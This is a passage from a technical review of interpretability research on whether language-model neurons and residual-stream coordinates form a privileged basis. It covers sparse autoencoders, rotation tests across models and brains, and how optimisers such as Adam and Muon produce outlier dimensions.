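A neuron can have a clear role in one circuit and do something else on other text. Arora and colleagues also gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one strong candidate for each digit. One neuron contributed more to sums ending in 1 than to other sums in 99.9% of comparisons, but its automatically generated description is about the word "and" before lists. Either the description is poor, or the neuron has a second function outside arithmetic.

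The agreement circuits contain similar cases. Gated neurons can take positive or negative values, so each sign gets its own description. For one neuron that helps carry the number of the subject, the positive description is about production processes, and the negative one includes French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va". The link to agreement is easy to see only in the negative description.

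An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, describes direct interventions on the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B using a few prompts. The neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic tokens, and did not correspond to clean concepts. Such a role can make a neuron useful in a circuit even when no short description covers all the text it fires on.

### How few neurons fire

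A circuit can be small even if most neurons in a layer are active, as long as few of them affect the task. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li et al., 2022) instead measures how many neurons are active, by counting the nonzero entries in the MLP activations of trained transformers. It found sparse activations at every depth in both language and vision models, with sparser activations in larger models.

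This is relevant to whether training makes activations sparser than ReLU alone does. If only 5% of neurons are active on a token, all at about the same strength, the kurtosis across neurons is about 18, well above the roughly 5.4 expected of an untrained ReLU layer.

Li and colleagues also found that sparsity emerged when they trained on random labels, random inputs, or an unlimited supply of data. The sparsity therefore can't depend entirely on rare, meaningful features in the data, which drive superposition in the toy models. This favours the idea that training itself produces sparse activity. But a network trained on random inputs has no natural concepts to assign to its neurons, so sparse activity can't be a sign that each neuron represents a concept.

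Counting zeros works less well for the gated MLPs in current models, whose neurons rarely output exactly zero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) look at how strongly gated neurons activate. They conclude that the neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their firing can be predicted. Arora and colleagues suggest that the change to gated MLPs may have let models represent more features without losing sparsity. Some newer architectures enforce sparsity directly by sending each token through only a few of many MLPs.

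### Looking for groups of neurons

If concepts sit on small groups of neurons, a method that looks for such groups should find useful features. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation to MLP activations. They arrange the activations in a matrix A, which we can write with one row for each neuron and one column for each token, and approximate it as

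A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern over neurons whose entries can be positive or negative. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature present in one token, which can't be negative. The resulting features are sparse combinations of neurons that fire together, and Y shows which tokens each feature is active on.

In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE latents did. They also beat a strong supervised baseline, the difference between a model's average activations with and without a concept. Related features reused the same combinations of neurons, which suggests a hierarchy where broad concepts share neurons and narrower ones add to them.

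The method is designed to find sparse combinations, so the sparsity of its features is not independent evidence that the model's own features are sparse. The steering results are more informative because they show that small groups of neurons can change the model's output, which would be unlikely if concepts could act only through patterns spread over most of the layer. But a small group of neurons still defines an off-axis direction, so these results support a preference for few neurons per feature and count against one neuron per feature.

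### Cammarata's case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had helped to make the case against neurons, gives a broader defence of them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. His main example is the image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now thinks detects a V shape common to both. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

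Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones, which can end up far from the first. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, unlike in superposition, a neuron's meanings are related within the network, even when people don't see the connection.

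He also attributes part of the problem to old architectures. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model in question, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

For language models, the main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, so these are not percentages of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Those two jobs could still be unrelated, as in the neuron for production processes and French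 verbs.

Mowshowitz warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90%. The 1.7% figure comes from Cammarata's 2023 work on GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports that he has since re-examined GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

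That is the main objection of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he finds the work interesting but thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough freedom, one can find a common theme for almost any set of inputs. A better test is whether the theme predicts responses to inputs not used to find it. The V shape does fairly well on this test if it correctly separates pool tables from snail shells, but a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" is hard to predict from its first link. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their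 common feature.

Other researchers doubt how much follows from the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, a concept can still depend on several neurons with different jobs, as the concept of Dallas seems to. In Hindustan Times, Nanda raises the related worry that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something else entirely when it fires together with one for socks. An SAE latent that covers both neurons would lie off the axes and could reveal something that separate descriptions of the two would miss.

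A high share of interpretable neurons also does not establish that the neuron axes are special, since a random mixture of neurons might get a plausible description too if the standard is loose enough. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

Even at Goodfire, the case for working directly with neurons applies only to MLPs. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

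## Sparse autoencoders and rotation tests in the residual stream

Much of the best-known work on sparse autoencoders applies them to the residual stream instead of the MLP activations. The architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special role, so we would expect latents there to lie off the coordinate axes whether or not training favours neurons. If the axes do turn out to have a special role, it probably comes from training rather than the architecture.

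### Latents compared with the stream's coordinates

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders mainly on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 coordinates. In the main comparison, the autoencoders had twice as many latents as the stream has coordinates. They compared the latents with the coordinate axes, random directions, principal components and independent components. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible, for example usually near zero and occasionally large.

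As in the automated test by Bricken and colleagues, the scores are correlations between predicted and true activations. GPT-4 explained each direction from five passages with strong activations, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict activations on ten others, half chosen for strong activations and half at random. Averaged over 150 directions of each kind, the latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. But ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the latents had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effects on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. Even in layer 1, the first five latents in the autoencoder's arbitrary order scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

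The comparison slightly favours the latents. A PCA direction counts as active on every input that falls on its positive side, while a latent is active only above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PCA and ICA, allowing only as many active directions per input as the autoencoder had on average. This removed only a small part of the latents' advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the residual stream's coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions. So when sparse autoencoder latents are more interpretable than those axes, they are outperforming a set of directions that is, on this measure, arbitrary.

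Finding autoencoder latents that lie off the residual axes and are easier to interpret than those axes would be compatible even with the strong claim that every feature has its own neuron. Suppose an MLP matched its features to its neurons perfectly. Whenever a neuron fires, the MLP adds to the stream a multiple of that neuron's output vector, which is a column of the down-projection V. An ideal autoencoder trained on the stream would find this column as a decoder vector. The column generally has nonzero entries in all of the stream's coordinates, so the latent would lie off the residual axes and be easier to interpret than any of them.

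Crowding isn't needed to explain the result either. Cunningham and colleagues also trained autoencoders with fewer latents than the stream has coordinates, and these latents were about as interpretable as those from larger autoencoders. The smaller autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they missed more of what the stream contains. But each interpretable direction they found could have had its own axis, and the architecture at this site doesn't favor that arrangement.

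A few residual stream coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have unusually large values. Cunningham and colleagues looked for an apostrophe latent by checking which latents were most active on an apostrophe in one sentence. The most active one read mainly from an outlier dimension. When they searched the coordinates themselves, three of the four most extreme were outlier dimensions. The other one responded to apostrophes at its strongest activations but to many other things at weaker ones. It was only the tenth-largest coordinate in the latent they eventually chose for apostrophes, so that latent does not lie along this coordinate's axis.

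Latents can also help edit a model's behaviour. In Pythia-410M, Cunningham and colleagues tried to change which name the model predicts to complete a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to". They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to change the predictions by the same amount. This suggests that the latents capture something the model uses. However, the study didn't compare the latents with the coordinate axes, only with PCA and an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty.

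Sparse autoencoders were less successful on MLP activations, where the comparison would be more directly about neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never became active. In some autoencoders with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

### Latents compared with neurons in earlier layers

An autoencoder trained on the residual stream could be rediscovering the output vectors of individual MLP neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the stream halfway through the model. Their latents include one for the Golden Gate Bridge, active on images and on descriptions in many languages, and one for errors in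 code.

In a random subset of latents from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had activity that correlated at 0.3 or less with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. Some of the best-matching neurons were inspected, and they had almost no resemblance in meaning to their latents. The latents did not correlate strongly with any coordinate of the residual stream either.

If most of these latents match features that MLPs computed, the strong claim is false for this model, because a feature with its own neuron should correlate almost perfectly with that neuron. But some latents may track features that don't come from MLPs, such as information moved by attention, and these latents need not have a matching neuron.

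The correlations could also be this low if each feature used very few neurons. In the earlier hypothetical layer, each feature uses two neurons and each neuron responds to 16 features. If the features are independent and vary equally, a neuron's activity is the sum of 16 equal parts, so its correlation with each feature is 1/√16, or 0.25, which is below 0.3. The correlation would be the same for a feature that used only one neuron and shared it with 15 other features. Low correlations with single neurons don't show whether a feature spreads over most of a layer or uses only one or two neurons that many features share.

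Templeton and colleagues also compared how easy latents and neurons are to interpret. They inspected 50 of each and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then explained 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text, and it did significantly better on the latents.

Another test measured specificity, or whether the described concept is present when the unit is active. Claude 3 Opus rated passages from 0, where the description is irrelevant, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text that activates the unit. Latents were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. The test does not measure whether a latent responds every time its concept appears, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to quantify.

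Like those in the study by Bricken and colleagues, these comparisons do not match neurons and latents for sparsity. Fewer than 300 of the roughly one million latents were active on an average token, so the average latent was active on less than 0.03% of tokens. The comparisons also set latents that describe the accumulated residual stream against neurons that describe one step in computing it. The results are good evidence that the latents are useful descriptions of the model, but they do not test for a bias toward sparsity in the neuron basis because there was no rotation control.

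### Rotating the axes of 12 language models

De Varda and colleagues ran a rotation test in the residual streams of 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one model each from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. Mamba's blocks also add their results to a residual stream, although Mamba is not a transformer.

The researchers distinguish two ways an axis can be special. It can recur in independently trained systems, or it can match a property that people can name. They test both with the same procedure. To compare a model with a target, they use one set of inputs to find, for each unit of the target, the model axis whose values correlate best with it, ignoring the sign. They then measure each pair's correlation on other inputs and average over all the target's units. Several target units can share the same best-matching axis.

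De Varda and colleagues then rotated the model's axes and repeated the matching. Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes, each through its own angle, so a fraction of the rotation can be made by turning each plane through that fraction of its angle. They increased the fraction in steps from zero to a full random rotation and averaged the results over ten random rotations.

The targets were brain responses, linguistic properties and the residual coordinates of other models. The brain responses came from two experiments that used functional MRI to record people reading sentences, and the units were voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in areas that respond to language. The linguistic properties included whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether "insects" is a correct category for "caterpillars". They also included people's ratings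 of how strongly a word relates to each of the senses and how pleasant, exciting or controllable the thing it names is.

| Target | Score on original axes minus score on rotated axes | Comparisons in which the original axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of Pythia-160M | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
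| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

In the comparison between models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. In every pair, the correlation fell as the amount of rotation increased. One of the 12 pairs was two Pythia-160M models with different random seeds. Their correlation on the original axes was higher, at 0.30, but it dropped about as much after rotation as in the other pairs. The higher correlation on the original axes than after rotation therefore does not depend on the models having the same architecture.

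### The distance from the best axes

A comparison with random axes can't show how good the original axes are, so De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximize the matching score. They started from the original axes and tested the result on held-out data. The trained rotation scored higher than the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. A single rotation trained for all the linguistic properties at once did about as well as separate ones, with average correlations ranging from 0.58 for the sensory ratings to 0.78 for grammatical sentences.

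The margin was smaller for brain responses. With all the voxels in the language areas, one experiment gave scores of 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the original axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the other experiment, the corresponding scores were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the original axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the best rotation.

The linguistic tests do not establish that some rotation could put all of a model's features on axes. They contain 14 yes-or-no properties and nine ratings, so a shared rotation has to provide good axes for only 23 targets. Even the smallest of these models have 768 coordinates, which leaves hundreds of axes unconstrained. If a model represents thousands of features in the stream, a rotation that suits these 23 targets may not put the other features on axes.

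The gap is evidence against the idea that the stream's axes coincide with familiar linguistic properties, but not against the weaker idea that training makes these axes better than random ones, since both results come from the same models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the original axes may be a compromise that concentrates information enough to limit interference but shares it enough to fit into a fixed number of dimensions.

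### Sparser readouts along the original axes

Matching scores measure how well single axes correspond to a target, not sparsity. In a second analysis that comes closer to measuring sparsity, de Varda and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each linguistic property (a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the property) and computed the kurtosis of its weights. In all 12 models, the typical readout had higher kurtosis on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones.

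They gave every coordinate the same variance before fitting the readouts, which removes the differences in scale that complicated Nanda's kurtosis result. But as with Nanda's result, high kurtosis does not mean the readouts depend on only a few coordinates.

The researchers also fitted the readouts themselves, so the model's later layers may read the same property with different weights, or may not use it at all. De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

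### When the difference appears in training

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the difference comes from training by examining 29 checkpoints (saved stages of training) for Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they matched two models of the same size that had been trained from different random seeds and with the data in a different order.

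Before training, the original axes beat rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, the gap had grown to 0.014. It increased in all five model sizes, mostly after about 30,000 steps, and was still growing when training ended.

In the four larger model sizes, the matching scores on the original, rotated and best axes all peaked between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The advantage of the original axes grew slowly through these changes, so it did not simply follow the overall similarity of the two models' axes. De Varda and colleagues also used a similarity measure that depends only on the distances between activation vectors, so rotation cannot affect it. In the two largest sizes, this measure rose throughout training, even while the matching scores fell.

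The near-zero gap at the start is only weak evidence that the architecture does not favour the coordinates. Before training, two models with different random weights have learned nothing on which their axes could agree, so a small gap would be unsurprising even if the architecture did favour the coordinates. The gap's gradual growth is better evidence that training contributes, and it fits a cause that acts at every update, such as the Adam optimiser.

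The contribution could also come from the MLPs. De Varda and colleagues propose that a residual coordinate may get most of its MLP input from a few neurons and so respond to the same things they do. If MLP neurons recur across models, as Yamins and Nayebi's theorem predicts under its assumptions, some residual coordinates would recur too. De Varda and colleagues leave this idea for future tests, and it would not require the MLP neurons to be sparse.

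### A small difference and some very large tokens

The difference in the stream is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% shared variance, and one of 0.25 to about 6%. A random axis therefore provides most of the information that a single axis does about another model's coordinate. The 12 comparisons are also not fully independent, because all the comparisons between models include Pythia-160M and seven of the 12 models are different sizes of GPT-2 or Mamba.

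A difference this small helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues found residual axes no more interpretable than random directions. Automated interpretability scores vary widely between directions, so 150 directions of each kind may be too few to detect a slight advantage. The two studies also measure different things. An axis can match a grammatical property slightly better than a random direction does without being easier for GPT-4 to describe.

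The size of the effect also depends on which tokens one includes. When de Varda and colleagues averaged the activations over a sentence, they left out the first token, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, the activation vectors of these tokens were orders of magnitude longer than those of the other tokens, and including them inflated the results.

Suppose, for example, that one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the others, and the rest vary equally and independently. On the original axes, the large coordinate doesn't affect the other 767. After a random rotation, every axis contains some of the large coordinate, and on more than three quarters of the axes it outweighs all the others combined. The rotated axes then mostly carry the same signal and match other targets badly. The original axes match them much better,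 even if no coordinate other than the large one has any special role. Giving all coordinates the same variance before the rotation would prevent this.

Excluding the extreme tokens therefore makes the linguistic results more credible, but it may also hide part of what makes the stream's axes special. If training puts extreme values on particular coordinates, as the outlier dimensions in the Pythia models suggest, that also makes the basis privileged, though it may tell us little about where the model represents ordinary features. Results for the same model can differ greatly depending on whether the measure includes these values.

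### Stronger axes in vision and hearing networks

The matching method comes from research on the senses. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares brain recordings with artificial networks trained on natural sensory data. This conference abstract, for work later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. It also reports that the original axes need fewer active neurons, which is a form of sparsity in the neuron basis.

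De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes in those systems come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. They suggest that language may require more sharing because the same vector has to support word endings, grammar, meaning and reasoning. The human language areas also seem to mix word meaning and grammar, which fits this explanation.

The difference could instead come from where in the network the measurements are made. In a convolutional image network such as AlexNet, a ReLU acts on each unit separately after nearly every layer. The residual stream of a language model has no such step, so one would expect weaker alignment with the axes there even if both kinds of network organised information in the same way.

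Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether having the right axes helps networks classify images. They trained 180 networks of two designs on small images, adding a term to the loss that pushed one layer's representation toward or away from that of a reference network. For every layer they tested, the networks pushed toward the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. They see this as support for the idea that elementwise nonlinearities make some axes better than others.

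The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the information they carry. The alignment measure depends on whole populations of neurons as well as single neurons, so pushing a layer away from the reference could also have removed useful information that no rotation would restore. A network pushed toward a trained reference also benefits from what the reference has learned. A cleaner test would change only the axes, without changing the distances between activation vectors.

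Applying the same matching and rotation procedure to the MLP activations of language models could separate the effect of language from the effect of the site. If the original axes of these activations came close to the best rotation, the weak preference in the residual stream would probably be due to the site. Otherwise, language would become a more plausible explanation.

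## Training experiments that weaken or strengthen alignment with the axes

De Varda and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser gives the residual stream's coordinates their slight advantage over rotated ones. This advantage grew slowly as the Pythia models trained. Studying finished models can't settle the cause, but other researchers have changed the optimiser or added constraints on the weights, then measured alignment with the axes again.

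### Why Adam depends on the coordinates and gradient descent does not

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, considers two matrices that affect a model only through their product:

W = UVᵀ

U and V each have k columns, so they share an inner dimension with k coordinates. If Q is a rotation of those coordinates, then (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ, so the original and rotated pairs give the same W and the same loss. An optimiser that treats all directions alike should also give the same W at every later step, whichever pair it starts from.

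Gradient descent does. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to W. The gradient is GV for U and GᵀU for V. For the rotated pair, the gradients are GVQ and GᵀUQ, which are the old gradients rotated by Q. A step of size η then gives

UQ − ηGVQ = (U − ηGV)Q

and likewise for V. The rotated pair is still the original pair rotated by Q, so the two products stay equal. The argument repeats at every step.

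Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so all of those weights move by the same distance η, regardless of the size of their gradients.

In the smallest case, U and V are single rows with two coordinates, and W is a number. Suppose both rows are (2, 1), so that W is 5, and the loss falls by one unit for each unit that W rises. The gradient for each row is then −(2, 1). With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves both rows to (2.2, 1.1), and W becomes 6.05. If we first rotate both rows by 45 degrees, they start at (0.71, 2.12) and move to (0.78, 2.33), and W is again 6.05. Adam instead adds 0.1 to every coordinate. From (2, 1) it reaches (2.1, 1.1), where W is 5.62.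 From the rotated start it reaches (0.81, 2.22), where W is 5.59, so the two copies no longer have the same W after one step.

The difference arises because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Swapping two coordinates or flipping a sign doesn't cause this problem. Adam can therefore treat the axes differently from other directions, but it treats all the axes alike.

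In the residual stream, the matrices that write to and read from the stream share an inner dimension of this kind, so the same reasoning applies as long as the normalisation layers don't operate on individual coordinates. It doesn't apply to the MLP activations, where a rotation changes the function, so even plain gradient descent can favour the neuron axes. Replacing Adam therefore tests its effect on alignment with the stream's axes, but doesn't remove the main reason to expect the neuron axes to matter.

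Singh tested the prediction inside attention heads, where the model uses two matrices, called queries and keys, only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that started with tiny random differences. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights, the pairs differed only by rounding error.

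However, an optimiser can depend on the axes without placing features on them. If a gradient lies along one axis, Adam's first step has length η. If the gradient is spread equally over 100 coordinates, each coordinate moves by η and the step has length 10η. Judged by this step alone, Adam favours spreading out. Singh also found that Adam's changes to the query–key products used more independent directions than gradient descent's did (an average effective rank of 17.1, compared with 12.3). This is roughly the opposite of the sparse solutions that the theory of diagonal networks predicts for gradient descent.

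### Replacing or rotating Adam

Elhage and colleagues ran the first transformer experiments in 2023, in the study that introduced the kurtosis test. Tim Dettmers had already reported that a few residual coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. Elhage's team found the same in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these among its 1,280 coordinates.

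They then trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote back. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the model with one shared rotation, the layers store their weights in rotated coordinates. When Elhage and colleagues examined the activations just before the MLPs in those coordinates, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The large values had followed the coordinates in which the optimiser updates the weights. With a different rotation at every read and write, only small tails remained, so the layers seem to build up the large values together. From these results and tests that ruled out LayerNorm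 and rounding error, the researchers provisionally concluded that Adam causes the heavy tails, but they did not train a model without it.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps.

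In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to remove the outliers without such slow training. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. They also changed the attention formula to softmax-1, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1. Under the standard formula the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token.

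The table compares models with both changes to models with neither. Kurtosis is averaged over all layers and all tokens except the first. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Kurtosis, standard | Kurtosis, modified | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60 million parameters | 77.9 | 7.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million | 141.5 | 7.3 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
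| GPT-2 style, 350 million | 161.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4 billion | 351.9 | 3.0 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 style, 130 million | 170.0 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

These models predict text just as well without heavy tails in the residual stream, so the tails look like a side effect of training. The choice of coordinates can still affect how fast a model learns. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomly rotating the whole parameter space slowed Adam's training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. But mixing only the weights that lead into the same output unit did not slow training, and rotations computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than in the original coordinates.

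### Adam is not the only cause

The separate runs by Kaul and colleagues suggest that Adam may not be the only cause of the outliers. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 lowered the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 515 to 446. In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on any token.

The type of normalisation also affects kurtosis. In shorter runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the kurtosis was 3.0 when each normalisation layer had a single learned scale, 188 with LayerNorm, and 381 with an RMSNorm that learns a scale for every coordinate. One can fold per-coordinate scales into the neighbouring matrices of a finished model, as the earlier rotation argument did. During training, however, each scale is a parameter for a single coordinate, so the optimiser is no longer the only part of training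 that depends on the axes.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reached a similar conclusion by keeping Adam and changing the architecture instead. They removed the normalisation layers and compensated with other changes, including scaling down what each block adds to the residual stream. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's average kurtosis rose above 600, while the modified model's stayed below 10 at about the same loss. This run covered only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than is normal for a model of that size. With the standard architecture, lowering the learning rate or weakening Adam's per-weight adaptation of step sizes also reduced the outliers.

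He and colleagues then tried SOAP, a less axis-dependent optimiser that runs Adam in rotated coordinates, which it keeps updating from the gradients. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

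Since then, interest has moved to Muon, which treats a weight matrix's gradient as a whole and takes equally large steps in all of the gradient's main directions. Muon commutes with the rotation in Singh's argument. But a model trained with Muon can still receive axis-dependent updates, because developers usually train embeddings and biases with Adam, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes. Token embeddings write directly to the residual stream.

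*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes the largest test so far, in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using their 2025 method, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. The method combines Muon with single-scale normalisation and an extra projection for the embeddings. It prevents extreme coordinates, and the model kept much more of its performance than an Adam-trained one when its numbers were stored with 4 bits. The survey cautions that the architectural changes make it hard to isolate Muon's contribution. *From Attention to Activation* found that changing the optimiser without the normalisation left kurtosis high, which supports this caution.

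Changing optimisers late in training seems to have less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam for fine-tuning. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to fine-tune a vision model after long training with Adam, and large outliers remained. They measured the output of the MLP's first matrix, so their outliers are inputs to single neurons rather than coordinates of the residual stream. Among three vision models, the more extensively trained ones had larger outliers, but the models also differ in their data, so training length may not be the whole explanation.

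### High kurtosis without aligned features

All of these experiments measure large values, and a few large values can greatly raise kurtosis without any feature lying on an axis. Suppose a residual vector has 1,000 coordinates. 999 of them are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, as they would be if features had random directions, and the other is always 30. The kurtosis across coordinates is about 225, but removing the large coordinate lowers it to 3. Kaul and colleagues use essentially this model to explain their results. They suspect that the outlier dimensions don't represent anything meaningful about the input, because the same ones are large whatever the text.

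He and colleagues also show mathematically that kurtosis tends to be high when a layer's activation vectors are similar for different inputs, which fits this suspicion. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 in the same layer where the average cosine between inputs peaked at over 0.8. Vectors that similar must share a large component, which can't do much to distinguish one input from another.

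Their measure can also miss features that do lie on axes. It computes each coordinate's typical size over all inputs and takes the kurtosis of those sizes. If every coordinate carried one feature, and all the features were equally rare and equally strong, the typical sizes would be identical and the measure would be 1, its lowest possible value, even though the stream was perfectly aligned.

These experiments therefore establish that the outliers were removed, but not that a preference for putting features on axes was removed. Even if every outlier dimension in the 200-million-parameter model carried its own feature, those features would account for at most 5% of the coordinates. The readout analysis by de Varda and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary features because it gave every coordinate the same variance, but they did not vary the optimiser.

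One could test whether Adam aligns ordinary features with the residual stream's coordinates by training the same transformer with Adam and with an optimiser that treats all rotations alike, then training sparse autoencoders on both. If it does, the latents should lie closer to those coordinates in the Adam-trained model. The MLP activations would be a useful comparison, because any alignment with neurons that comes from the nonlinearity should remain when the optimiser changes. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that autoencoder latents align with the outlier dimensions, but they give no data and leave the question for future work.

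### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen alignment with the axes. They trained transformers on Python code with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After each step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

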